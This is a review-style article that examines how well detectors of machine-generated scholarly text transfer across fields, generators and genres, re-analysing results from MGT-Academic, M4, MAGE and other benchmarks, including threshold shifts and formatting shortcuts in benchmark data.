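The MGT-Academic dataset contains 749,625 texts from the humanities, the social sciences and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics, here including medicine). The human texts come from arXiv preprints, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright e-books. Five models reworded them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Moonshot's Kimi.

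For each generator and each group of fields, Liu and colleagues took equal numbers of human and machine texts, trained on 80% of them and tested on the rest. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller encoder, on up to 10,000 texts at a time. For the zero-shot detectors, they used 1,000 training texts to find the threshold with the highest F1.

In-domain, the fine-tuned detectors scored between 0.966 and 0.997. Binoculars scored between 0.68 and 0.92 and Fast-DetectGPT between 0.68 and 0.90, and both did worst on text from the two OpenAI models. The scores appear to be F1 for the machine class alone, and half of each test set is machine text, so flagging every text would score 0.67 (precision 0.5, recall 1). Binoculars therefore did hardly better than that on STEM texts by GPT-3.5.

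### A new field or a new generator

Liu and colleagues next applied each detector, with its old threshold, to a different group of fields or to a different generator. Averaging the results in their appendix gives these F1 scores for the human-or-machine task:

| Detector | No change | New field | New generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.992 | 0.987 | 0.955 |
| DistilBERT, fine-tuned | 0.980 | 0.936 | 0.829 |
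| Binoculars | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.802 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.730 |

RoBERTa's generalisation gap between fields is about 0.005. Its lowest score in 30 tests on a new field was 0.907, when it was trained on the humanities and tested on STEM texts written by GPT-3.5. The next lowest was 0.959. DistilBERT lost more, and how much it lost depended on which fields it moved between. It averaged 0.87 on STEM after training on the humanities, but 0.96 after training on the social sciences.

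Performance fell more when the generator changed than when the field changed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it can degrade severely. Nearly all of the severe losses, however, involve GPT-3.5, the oldest of the five models. DistilBERT fell from 0.97 to between 0.55 and 0.67 when it was trained on GPT-3.5's texts and tested on those of the other four. Without GPT-3.5, the difference between changing the generator and changing the field almost disappears. RoBERTa then averages 0.989 on a new generator and 0.992 on a new field, and DistilBERT averages 0.923 and 0.940.

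Even the losses involving GPT-3.5 varied by field. A RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-3.5's STEM texts scored 0.67 on GPT-4o mini's STEM texts. With the same change of generator, the score was 0.985 in the humanities and social sciences. So one can't fully separate the loss caused by a new generator from the field in which it occurs.

Liu and colleagues also say that the best threshold for a zero-shot detector varies so much between fields that consistent performance is hard to achieve. Their figures only weakly support this for the two strongest zero-shot methods. On Llama's texts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.87 to 0.89 in the social sciences and 0.80 to 0.82 in the other two groups, whichever group its threshold came from. Some fields were harder for it than others. Thresholds transferred much less well between generators than between fields. On GPT-4o mini's texts, Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.535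 with a threshold set on Llama's texts and 0.719 with one set on GPT-4o mini's.

### Naming the generator

In model attribution, the detector chooses among six possible answers, a human or one of the five generators, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time. The single-score methods did little better, with F1 between 0.12 and 0.29. When Liu and colleagues gave a classifier five of these scores together, its F1 was still poor, at about 0.36.

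Fine-tuned encoders did much better, but they suffered from a change of field. These are the results for RoBERTa:

| Trained on | Tested on humanities | Tested on STEM | Tested on social sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.762 |
| STEM | 0.727 | 0.883 | 0.814 |
| Social sciences | 0.727 | 0.827 | 0.818 |

Liu and colleagues do not label the axes of their table for identifying which generator wrote a text. If its rows are the training fields, as in their table for the human-or-machine task, a detector trained on the humanities identified the generator of STEM texts with an F1 of 0.674, compared with 0.883 for one trained on STEM. On the same move from the humanities to STEM, DistilBERT's F1 fell to 0.592 and that of DeBERTa, a newer encoder, fell to 0.689.

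The losses vary widely. A detector trained on the social sciences did slightly better on STEM than on its own fields. Adding 100 to 800 labelled texts from the new field to the training set raised scores by only 3.7% on average.

We can learn little about ordinary screening from these losses, because an editor who wants to know whether a machine wrote a submission does not need to identify the generator. The losses would matter to someone trying to trace a batch of suspicious papers to one tool.

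### Adding a generator to a trained detector

New generators keep appearing, and Liu and colleagues tested whether a trained attribution detector can learn to recognize an additional one without being retrained from scratch. They first trained it on text from humans and four generators, then introduced a fifth.

In one set of tests, the detector saw only 1, 5 or 20 examples per class. The steadiest method left the encoder as it was and computed an average position for each class:

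$$p_c = \frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{x \in S_c} f(x)$$

Here $S_c$ is the set of examples of class $c$, and $f(x)$ is the list of numbers the encoder produces for text $x$. The method gives a new text the label of the nearest $p_c$. Twenty examples were not much better than one. With two new generators at once, the score dropped from about 0.67 to below 0.6.

In another set, the detector trained on the full data for the new generator but had little or no access to the old data. This led to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new examples overwrites what a model learned from old ones. RoBERTa's average F1 was 0.60. Replaying 100 stored examples of each old class raised it to 0.66, still far below the 0.84 it reached when trained on all the classes together. With two new generators, the best of several techniques gave only about 0.5. Anyone who needs attribution would apparently do better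 to keep the old training data and retrain on everything after each major release.

### What "field" means in this dataset

The three groups differ in more than subject matter. The STEM texts are arXiv preprints and Wikipedia articles, though medicine and chemistry come only from Wikipedia. The humanities texts are Gutenberg books and Wikipedia articles, with no journal papers. A detector trained on the humanities and tested on STEM therefore also goes from books, many of them a century old, to recent preprints written in LaTeX, the typesetting code used in mathematics and physics. Any loss of accuracy could come from the change in genre or period as easily as from the change in field.

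The social sciences group draws on all three sources: arXiv for economics, Gutenberg for education, and Wikipedia for every subject. This may be why detectors trained on it performed so well on STEM. Their advantage in model attribution was less consistent on the humanities. DistilBERT (0.718 against 0.651) and DeBERTa (0.730 against 0.706) did better after training on the social sciences than on STEM, but RoBERTa scored 0.727 either way.

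Wikipedia articles distort the results in the other direction. Every group contains them, so part of each test on a "new" field comes from a genre the detector was trained on. Accuracy might well fall further than these figures suggest if a detector moved from physics preprints to history journals, with no encyclopaedia articles in either set.

The machine texts have little variety. Each source had its own editing prompt. The arXiv prompt told the model to make a section "more fluent and elegant" and state what was innovative about the research. Because all the machine texts are AI-polished, the transfer results do not cover papers that a model wrote from a title or a plan.

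The human and machine texts also differ in length and formula markup. In physics, the human texts average about 1,100 tokens and GPT-3.5's about 250. In medicine, where everything comes from Wikipedia, both average about 190. Liu and colleagues allowed a human text up to 500 dollar signs, which mark formulas in LaTeX, but discarded machine texts with more than 50. A detector could use either difference as a shortcut, which may explain some of the near-perfect scores.

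Liu and colleagues accepted human texts posted before December 2023, which they give as the release date of ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been available for a year by then, so some of their human texts may be machine-assisted. Abdalla, Malberg and colleagues (2023), in *A Benchmark Dataset to Distinguish Human-Written and Machine-Generated Scientific Papers*, avoided this problem by excluding papers published after November 2022.

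### Unfamiliar generators in 2023

That dataset extends one that Mosca, Abdalla and colleagues introduced in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction* (2023), which reports one of the first transfer tests on scientific papers. They took the titles of real arXiv papers and had SCIgen, GPT-2, ChatGPT and Galactica (a language model trained on scientific documents) write an abstract, introduction and conclusion for each. They trained three detectors on these texts and on human-written papers, then tested them on papers by GPT-3, whose output was not in the training set.

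| Detector built on | Accuracy, familiar generators and human papers | Share of GPT-3 papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99.96% | 25.9% |
| Galactica | 98.3% | 24.6% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 23% |

All three detectors, including the one that was itself a version of GPT-3, missed about three-quarters of the unfamiliar papers. DetectGPT, the zero-shot method that Fast-DetectGPT later improved on, flagged none of them.

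Mosca and colleagues report that extra training on GPT-3 papers solved much of the problem, since the Galactica detector then flagged 70% of them and RoBERTa 100%. But RoBERTa's improvement was useless in practice, because the retrained detector also wrongly flagged 64% of a separate set of human papers, whose text had come from a different PDF reader. It flagged ChatGPT's papers at almost the same rate, 63%. A test set of only machine papers cannot reveal this failure, because a program that flagged everything would score 100% on it.

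These results are now mainly of historical interest because the generators are obsolete and the detectors were trained on only a few thousand machine-written papers. Mosca and colleagues call the GPT-3 test out-of-domain, but they changed the generator, not the field, so their figures are not evidence that detectors fail in other disciplines.

### Leaving out one field at a time

Zhang, Ge and Liu (2024) test the effect of field more cleanly in *Nuanced Multi-class Detection of Machine-Generated Scientific Text*. They collected about 50,000 abstracts, all labelled by field, from a single large corpus of papers. Some were the human originals, and ChatGPT produced the others by paraphrasing an abstract, summarising an introduction, or writing an abstract from only a title. The detector had to sort each abstract into one of these four classes.

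Zhang and colleagues used SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers. With all the fields in its training set, it was right about 96.98% of the abstracts. They then left out one field at a time and tested on that field:

| Field left out of training | Accuracy on that field |
|---|---|
| Physics | 97.38% |
| Engineering | 96.49% |
| Computer science | 96.21% |
| Biology | 94.85% |
| Medicine | 93.68% |

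Accuracy averaged 95.7% over the five fields, a loss of 1.3 percentage points. Accuracy on medical abstracts fell by 3.3 points, which doubled the error rate from about 3% to 6%. Some of that drop may not be due to transfer, because the 96.98% baseline is an average over a mixture of fields, and medical abstracts could be harder to classify even for a detector trained on them.

Unlike MGT-Academic, this design holds the genre, source, generator and prompts constant. It is also a fairly easy test, because a detector trained on four sciences, including biology, has less to learn about medicine than one trained only on physics. The accuracy also doesn't show how often human authors would be falsely accused, because mistaking a paraphrase for a summary counts as an error too.

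### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Rodriguez and colleagues moved a detector from physics to biomedicine, but they used text generated by GPT-2. More recent experiments mostly change the genre rather than the field. *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* (2026), for instance, trains a detector on abstracts and tests it on news, reviews and answers to questions generated by the same language model. A detector could fail that test and still work well on abstracts from another discipline.

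*AINL-Eval 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to detect machine-written scientific abstracts in Russian, in which entrants had to handle unfamiliar domains and generators. The best system's accuracy was 91.2% on the development set and 86.4% on the final test. Entrants faced both changes together, so the results don't show how much of the roughly five-point drop came from each.

Other researchers compare disciplines without moving a detector between them. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) averages the AUROC of several detectors on student essays and finds 0.87 for medicine, 0.84 for history and 0.73 for physics, but the medicine figure is based on only four essays and the physics figure on three. In *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025), by contrast, a RoBERTa baseline did particularly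 badly in medicine and economics. The two results conflict on medicine, and neither is good evidence that a particular discipline is hard to judge.

Results on general text contradict Liu and colleagues' ranking of the effects of new generators and new domains. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports on detectors trained on answers by ChatGPT and by people. RoBERTa kept an AUROC of 0.976 or more on the same kind of text from five unfamiliar generators. On a different collection of questions and answers, DeBERTa dropped to between 0.50 and 0.61, close to guessing, while ELECTRA, an encoder of the same family, stayed above 0.91. The new domain therefore caused the loss of accuracy, and the size of the loss depended on the encoder. Together, the two sets of results don't support a general rule about whether generators or domains matter more.

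Two Chinese benchmarks, neither limited to scholarly text, show that the loss depends heavily on which domain a detector is trained on and which it moves to. In *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a detector trained on news correctly classified 86% to 89% of the texts in each of four other domains. The same detector trained on questions and answers averaged 80% and fell to 62% on legal text. Each figure uses a threshold chosen on labelled text from the new domain, so recalibration would not have prevented the loss. Yet *C-ReD* (2026) lists questions and answers among the better domains to train on. Which training text transfers well evidently depends on the dataset and detector.

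### When "poor transfer" is a fair description

Transfer is poor for model attribution, for the detectors of 2023 when tested on a new generator, and for some of the weaker encoders since. A well-trained detector that only has to tell human from machine abstracts transfers better to a neighbouring science, with measured losses of a few points at most.

Even a small drop in F1 may be serious for an editor if it comes from false accusations. RoBERTa's lowest F1 on a new field in MGT-Academic was 0.907, on STEM texts. On a test set with equal numbers of human and machine texts, a detector that missed 17% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged no human ones would get that score, and so would one that caught every machine text but wrongly flagged about 20% of the human ones. A journal could tolerate the first detector but not the second, and Liu and colleagues publish no false positive rates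 that would show which of the two RoBERTa resembled.

*SnapJudge* (2026) presents a detector for mathematical papers and reports its false positive rates. On four public datasets from outside its domain, including peer reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS, the detector wrongly flagged at most 0.02% of human texts, and its detection rates mostly matched those of the best specialised methods. When a generator was held out of training, the detection rate fell by 4.1 percentage points on prose and 6.8 on proofs. Unfamiliar material therefore led this detector mainly to miss machine-written texts, and very rarely to flag human ones.

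## Why does a detector fail on a field it was not trained on?

A detector can lose accuracy in a new field because its threshold no longer suits the scores, or because the scores no longer separate human from machine text. Recalibration can fix only the first problem.

### The scores move and the threshold stays

The following numbers are illustrative. In the field where a developer tuned a detector, human texts score 0 on average and machine texts score 3. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags any text that scores above 2, which includes 2.3% of human texts. In a second field, where human and machine texts are both more predictable, both averages are 1.5 higher. The same threshold is now half a standard deviation above the human average, so the detector flags 31% of human texts.

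| | Human average | Machine average | Human texts flagged | Machine texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original field | 0 | 3 | 2.3% | 84% | 0.98 |
| Both averages rise | 1.5 | 4.5 | 31% | 99% | 0.98 |
| Only the human average rises | 1.5 | 3 | 31% | 84% | 0.86 |

When both averages rise, the AUROC stays at 0.98 because the distance between them has not changed. The detection rate goes up, so a test on machine texts alone would make the new field look easier. A threshold of 3.5 would restore the original error rates. When only the human average rises, a threshold of 3.5 brings the false positive rate back down to 2.3%, but the detection rate drops from 84% to 31%.

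A real detector's false-positive rate can also change from one dataset to another, though sometimes only slightly. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of their zero-shot detector to flag 5% of human texts on one general benchmark. The same threshold flagged 6.95% of human texts on another.

Text length alone can make a detector fail on a new field. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) explains that the scores of human-written texts spread out as the texts get shorter. If a score is an average over independent tokens, cutting passages from 200 tokens to 20 widens the spread by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and a threshold that flagged 1% of the long passages would flag about 23% of the short ones. If the average human score also changes with length, the false positive rate may fall instead, and the detector then misses more machine text. An abstract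 and a full introduction from the same journal may therefore need different thresholds.

Elazar and Antoniak found that the mixture estimate's error on older computer-science papers was about seven times larger for review papers than for others. This difference between genres is the clearest sign in scholarly text that scores for human writing shift. A change of discipline may matter less, since Fast-DetectGPT did about equally well on Llama's texts in MGT-Academic whichever group of fields its threshold came from.

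Other settings can also be wrong for a new domain. *Beyond Raw Detection Scores* (2026) describes a method that adjusts each token's score using its neighbours' scores, with parameters learned from examples. Neighbouring scores differ sharply in the news texts of the XSum dataset but are more alike in arXiv papers. Parameters learned on XSum therefore smooth the arXiv scores too little, and performance drops.

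*CrisisFake* tests detectors on social-media posts about disasters with their published thresholds, where these exist, and again with thresholds set on 6,000 separate texts. If a detector still does badly with the new threshold, the problem is its score rather than a misplaced threshold. A published threshold is specific to one setup, so *CrisisFake* uses the Binoculars threshold only with the pair of Falcon models for which Binoculars' developers chose it.

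### Stretches that a person could have written

No threshold can separate sentences that people and machines write identically. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, point out that even a fully machine-written text contains such stretches, for instance stock phrases and conventional descriptions. Let $\alpha$ be their share of the text, and let $\delta$ measure, from 0 to 1, how far the machine's other sentences differ in distribution from human ones. If the sentences are independent, the number that even the best possible detector needs to reach a given AUROC grows at least in proportion to

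$$\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2\,\delta^2}$$

If half of a machine-written text is human-like, the detector needs about four times as much text as it would if none of it were. Abstracts in some disciplines follow a tight template, which might raise the human-like share $\alpha$ there. Wu and colleagues do not compare disciplines, so this is a conjecture for scholarly writing.

### Learning the corpus instead of the author

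A fine-tuned detector may learn the subject or style of its training texts instead of authorship. Pairing each human text with a machine text on the same topic prevents the detector from telling them apart by topic, but it can still learn to rely on words that signal authorship in only one field. Suppose human physicists often write "ansatz" and language models rarely do. A detector trained on physics papers could then treat the word as evidence of a human author. Economists hardly ever use it, so their papers would lack that evidence no matter who wrote them.

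In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built detectors that are easier to inspect than a fine-tuned encoder. They described each text by 30 measurable features and trained standard classifiers on two benchmarks, PAN CLEF (essays, news and fiction) and COLING (a broader set that includes scientific papers and peer reviews). They then applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among the features that contributed to it. The PAN CLEF detector relied most on the variety of parts of speech, while the COLING detector relied on the number of paragraphs, a formatting artefact, and on how much a compression program could shrink the text. Pudasaini and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned to recognise particular collections of text.

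The SHAP results support that conclusion better than the transfer scores do. One detector trained on PAN CLEF had an F1 of 0.969 on that corpus and 0.672 on COLING, but the same algorithm trained on COLING reached only 0.785 there. The change of corpus therefore accounts for about 11 of the 30 points lost, and the rest reflects how hard COLING is for these features. Even 0.785 is poor, because about 63% of the texts in the COLING test that Pudasaini and colleagues analysed in detail were machine-written, and flagging every text would score 0.77. Their best COLING detector wrongly flagged 74% of the human texts in that test (2,753 of 3,720).

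The 30 features did not include individual words, so the experiment mainly shows reliance on a corpus's style and layout rather than its topics. No experiment discussed here isolates topic shortcuts on scholarly text. Zhang and colleagues measured small losses when they left out one science at a time, which suggests that such shortcuts do little harm between neighbouring sciences when the genre, generator and prompts stay the same.

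Results on Chinese text fit the view that training data creates some of the difficulty. In *C-HAT-Bench*, zero-shot detectors did poorly in much the same domains whether a model had written the whole text or worked on it with a person, but the hardest domain for fine-tuned detectors changed between these two settings. *C-ReD* reports that general-purpose language models mostly failed when only asked to spot machine text. They did much better when the prompt also gave the domain's context or described its style, although academic writing remained difficult.

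### Confident errors on unfamiliar human text

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, measured how a strong fine-tuned detector performs when only the domain changes. They used MAGE, a benchmark of texts from ten sources, including Yelp reviews, XSum news and scientific writing, with machine texts by 27 generators. They trained RoBERTa-large on nine sources and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each source in turn. The pool of generators stayed the same.

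Together, the ten tests contained 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts. For 99.4% of the texts, the detector gave a probability of machine authorship of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these confident classifications were correct. Of the roughly 3,080 confident errors, 3,019 were human texts that the detector labelled as machine-written. These made up 60.4% of all the human texts.

This is far worse than its performance on familiar domains. There, the RoBERTa-large detector averaged 89.2% accuracy across the human and machine classes, so it flagged at most 21.6% of the human texts as machine-written.

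The AUROC shows little of this because it depends only on the order of the scores. The average AUROC was 0.982 on familiar domains and 0.934 on unfamiliar ones. If a human text scores 0.97 and a machine text 0.999, the pair counts as a success, although any ordinary threshold would flag both. An editor who wanted to flag only 1% of human texts would need a much higher threshold, set on human text from the new domain. Even then, the detector would catch only 58.8% of machine texts, compared with 80.1% on familiar domains. The misplaced threshold explains most of the false accusations, but the scores also overlap more than they do on familiar domains, and recalibration does not remove that overlap.

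The detector may have learned to recognise human writing from nine particular sources and classified most other writing as machine text. This explanation fits, but Shen and colleagues do not establish what the detector had learned.

They tried two repairs. The first adapts the detector with ten human and ten machine texts from the new domain. Beforehand, they practised this adaptation repeatedly on the nine familiar sources, so that a few small training steps would be enough on the tenth. They updated only a small set of added weights and the classification head. The second repair combines the original detector's probability $p_o$ with the adapted detector's probability $p_a$:

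$$p = w\,p_o + (1-w)\,p_a, \qquad w = 2\,|p_o - 0.5|$$

The original detector thus counts for more the further its output is from 0.5. The averages were:

| | AUROC | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar domains | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| New domain, original detector | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| New domain, adapted detector | 0.938 | 62.5% |
| New domain, both combined | 0.947 | 69.0% |

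Adaptation alone recovers about a sixth of the lost detection rate, and the combination recovers nearly half. These fractions are rough because the figures for familiar domains come from a different test set. On scientific text, adaptation lowered the detection rate from 72.0% to 69.4%, while the combination raised it to 76.8%. Shen and colleagues' claim that the combination improved on the original detector in all ten domains holds for AUROC but not for the detection rate, which fell from 66.2% to 63.6% on ELI5, a set of questions and answers.

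The formula also implies that the combination cannot prevent the false accusations at an ordinary threshold such as 0.5. If $p_o$ is at least 0.95, then $w$ is at least 0.9, and the combined score is at least 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 whatever the adapted detector's output. All 3,019 human texts would still score far above 0.5. The combination improves the ranking of the texts, but an editor would have to recalibrate to benefit from it.

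Shen and colleagues also tested detectors on a different kind of scholarly text from the one they were trained on, though the generators differed too. They trained one detector on peer reviews and tested it on FAID, a benchmark of student theses and paper abstracts. It caught 34.0% of the machine texts at a 1% false positive rate, while a detector trained on FAID caught 92.4%. The FAID detector caught 83.2% of machine-written reviews, while the detector trained on reviews caught 99.9%. A third detector, trained on 1,000 texts from the general benchmark MIRAGE, had an AUROC of 0.920 on FAID but a detection rate of only 4.2%. FAID also includes texts that people and models wrote together, which may explain part of these losses. Pooling training data from several benchmarks did not solve the problem, as the best pooled detector had an AUROC of 0.828 on FAID.

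### Clues that change sides

Suppose that machine texts in the illustrative example's new field scored 1.5 points below human texts instead of 3 points above. The AUROC would be 0.14, and any threshold would flag a larger share of human texts than of machine texts. Reversing the score would help, but an editor would need labelled texts from the new field to know that.

In *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three language models on books by seven writers, including Jane Austen, Plato and Mark Twain, and had the models continue passages in each writer's style. The detector Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.99 on ordinary ChatGPT text but only 0.09 on imitations by Qwen3-4B, meaning it rated the human passage as more machine-like than the imitation in 91% of pairs. They call this reversal the feature-inversion trap.

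Gao and colleagues looked for the clue that had reversed in the internal activations of GPT-2. Let $v_G$ be the difference between a machine text's activations and a human text's in news, and $v_S$ the same difference in literary text. They searched for the direction $w$, a vector of length 1, that minimises

$$\sum_i (w \cdot v_{G,i})(w \cdot v_{S,i})$$

The product is negative when the difference has opposite signs in news and literature, so the minimum gives the direction with the strongest reversal. To check that detectors respond to this direction, Gao and colleagues shuffled the words of texts into nonsense and sorted the shuffled texts by their position along it. Most detectors could tell the top group from the bottom group. When the researchers sorted the texts along an unrelated direction, the detectors did little better than chance.

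The reversed clue seems to be word variety. On one measure of it, human news texts averaged 10.0 and machine continuations 6.6, while Austen's passages averaged 12.0 and their imitations 13.1. A detector that treats low variety as a sign of machine writing will therefore tend to rate Austen's passages as more machine-like than the imitations.

Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary changes of domain rarely cause such reversals. The AUROC was below 0.5 in 93 of 147 tests on the literary texts, but in only 25 of 140 on M4, a general benchmark that includes arXiv text and peer reviews. Fifteen of those 25 came from one weak detector based on entropy. Five of the other ten were on arXiv text by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.99 on that model's peer reviews and 0.22 on its arXiv text. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.99 and 0.89. Reversal can therefore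 occur between genres of scholarly writing, depending on the generator, but M4 does not show whether it occurs between disciplines.

Changing the generator can reverse how a score ranks human and machine texts, even when the domain stays the same. On one benchmark, Tang and colleagues found that average log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.03 for texts by OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and 0.78 for texts by the larger GPT-OSS-120B.

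Simple stylistic features can also be more common in human text in one general collection and more common in machine text in another. Pudasaini and colleagues report that human texts in PAN CLEF contain more discourse markers (linking expressions) on average than machine texts, 0.66 per text against 0.51, while in COLING the machine texts contain more, 0.55 against 0.38. Modal verbs such as "might" show the same reversal.

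### Do particular habits of writing predict the loss?

*Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis* tries to link accuracy losses to measurable features of the texts. Xia, Stańczak and Roth collected 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: arXiv abstracts, news, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven generators each wrote a counterpart to every text under each of six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 machine texts. The researchers trained a separate detector for each of the 168 combinations of generator, domain and strategy, first with a version of RoBERTa and then with DeBERTa. They then changed the prompting strategy, generator or domain, one at a time.

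Detectors were nearly perfect when tested on the same kind of text they were trained on. Among the prompting strategies, one that included three human examples was the hardest to transfer to or from, with accuracy of 80% to 89%. Changing the domain lowered accuracy the most. Detectors trained on abstracts fell to as low as 57% on news, little better than guessing.

For each of 80 features, such as the frequency of passive verbs, Xia and colleagues computed how far the gap between human and machine texts differed between training and test:

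$$\Delta_f = (f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{train}} - (f_{\text{human}} - f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{test}}$$

They then correlated this shift with accuracy. These are the strongest overall correlations, regardless of sign:

| What changed | DeBERTa | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting strategy | Passive voice, 0.11 | Present tense, 0.12 |
| Generator | Past tense, 0.42 | The pronoun "it", 0.39 |
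| Domain | Passive voice, 0.30 | Passive voice, 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy. Xia and colleagues note that abstracts contain more passives than the other texts, and suggest that this makes them a poor source of training data. Some correlations within a single setting were much higher. For product reviews written by Llama, the number of short sentences had a correlation above 0.7 with accuracy across prompting strategies. But with 80 features and so many settings, chance alone would produce some high values. After the strictest correction for the number of features tested, 15 features remained significant for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa when the generator changed, but none remained significant for either model when the domain changed.

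The method may also miss some causes. It defines the shift from abstracts to news as the exact opposite of the shift from news to abstracts. If both moves reduce accuracy equally, their contributions to the correlation cancel out, so a feature that harms transfer in both directions can appear irrelevant. Xia and colleagues caution that correlations do not establish causes, and they suspect that broad differences between domains matter more than any single feature. Abstracts are also the only scholarly texts in their data, so the correlations cannot show which writing habits would reduce the accuracy of a detector trained on physics and used on economics.

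## Do the benchmarks test authorship or formatting?

Most of the evidence that detectors work on scientific text comes from a few public benchmarks, which are collections of texts labeled as human-written or machine-written. In several, the human texts are laid out differently from the machine texts. A detector can then score almost perfectly by using the positions of line breaks, which doesn't help it classify text from other sources.

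### How the benchmarks descend from one another

Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) assembled *M4*, a collection that several later ones build on. For its arXiv part, they took 3,000 abstracts from a corpus on Kaggle and had six language models each write an abstract from every title. Another part pairs human peer reviews of machine-learning papers, taken from the PeerRead collection, with reviews by the same models.

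M4 then supplied training data for two competitions. Entrants in the English track of the first, *SemEval-2024 Task 8* (Wang, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024), trained on text from M4's five English sources. *GenAI Content Detection Task 1* (Wang, Shelmanov and colleagues, 2025) merged an enlarged version of M4 with two other collections, HC3 and MAGE, for the second competition, held at the COLING conference in 2025. Each release reused human abstracts from the previous one and kept much of their formatting.

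Three other benchmarks have separate origins. Liu, Yao and colleagues (*On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content*, 2023) built GPABench2 from 150,000 human abstracts in computer science, physics, and the humanities and social sciences. They had ChatGPT write abstracts from the titles alone, complete half-finished ones and polish whole ones. Yu, Chen and colleagues (*CHEAT*, 2023) did something similar with 15,395 computing abstracts from the IEEE's online library. Kashnitsky, Herrmannova and colleagues (*Overview of the DAGPap22 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers*, 2022) ran DAGPap22, a competition on excerpts from human and machine-written papers, with material from the publisher Elsevier.

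Reported detector scores on these benchmarks are close to perfect. RoBERTa correctly classified 100% of M4's arXiv test abstracts when ChatGPT had written the machine half, while four people who judged a sample averaged 72%. CheckGPT, Liu, Yao and colleagues' detector, scored above 99.9% on abstracts that ChatGPT had written from a title. Five encoders reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the same task in CHEAT. Entrants in DAGPap22 exceeded an F1 of 99%, according to *Overview of the DagPap24 Shared Task on Detecting Automatically Generated Scientific Papers* (Chamezopoulos, Herrmannova and colleagues, 2024).

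Scores were much lower when the test texts came from new sources. The COLING organisers' RoBERTa detector correctly classified 96.2% of texts held back from the training collections, but only 74.9% of the final test set, which drew on exam essays, peer reviews and other material. Edited texts in the test set also caused part of that drop. *Advacheck at GenAI Detection Task 1* (Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues, 2024) describes the winning detector, which had a macro-F1 of 0.831 and made most of its mistakes on two sources whose compilers had rewritten or otherwise edited texts.

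M4 warns that repeated line breaks and bullet points in machine texts could give detectors an easy cue. It also applies LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, and concludes that its detectors relied on word distribution and not on artefacts in the machine texts. But the human texts had artefacts too, and because LIME scores words, it is unlikely to reveal that a detector responds to the spaces between them.

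### A classifier that ignores the words

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, tested how well a program can tell machine texts from human ones on these benchmarks without using any words. They took ten sets of English texts: the arXiv abstracts and the peer reviews from M4, SemEval-2024 and COLING-2025, the computer-science and physics abstracts from GPABench2, the abstracts from CHEAT, and paper introductions from IDMGSP, the dataset of Mosca and colleagues. Of the machine texts, they kept only those that a model had written from scratch.

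Voznyuk and Grabovoy reduced each text to 27 numbers, including its length, its average word length, the share of its words that appear only once, and how often it contains a comma, a digit or a line break. None of the numbers depends on which words the text contains. They then trained a logistic regression, which they call a surface probe, to separate human from machine texts using these numbers. It has the same formula as a fine-tuned detector's classification head, but takes the 27 numbers as input instead of the encoder's output.

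They normalised the format by replacing line breaks and runs of spaces with single spaces, and curly quotes and long dashes with plain ones, then ran the probe again. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the frequencies of words and word pairs, which formatting cannot affect.

| Texts | Probe, macro-F1 | Probe after normalising | Four formatting features alone, AUROC | Word frequencies, macro-F1 |
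|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2024, arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4, arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING-2025, arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| Peer reviews, three sets | 0.854–0.959 | 0.839–0.954 | 0.708–0.822 | 0.947–0.998 |
| IDMGSP introductions | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2, computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2, physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
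| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

The four formatting features are the rates of line breaks, runs of spaces, curly quotes and long dashes. On the arXiv abstracts, these features separate the classes almost perfectly, and normalising the format lowers the probe's macro-F1 by 0.20 to 0.27. On the other seven sets, the drop is at most 0.027.

The human arXiv abstracts kept the line wrapping of their source, with a median line of 76 characters, while the machine abstracts came from the models' interfaces with a median line of about 480. In M4, every human abstract contains a double space, but only 2.2% of the machine abstracts do. A rule that labels abstracts with a double space as human and the rest as machine-written therefore correctly classifies 98.9% of a balanced sample, the average of 100% and 97.8%.

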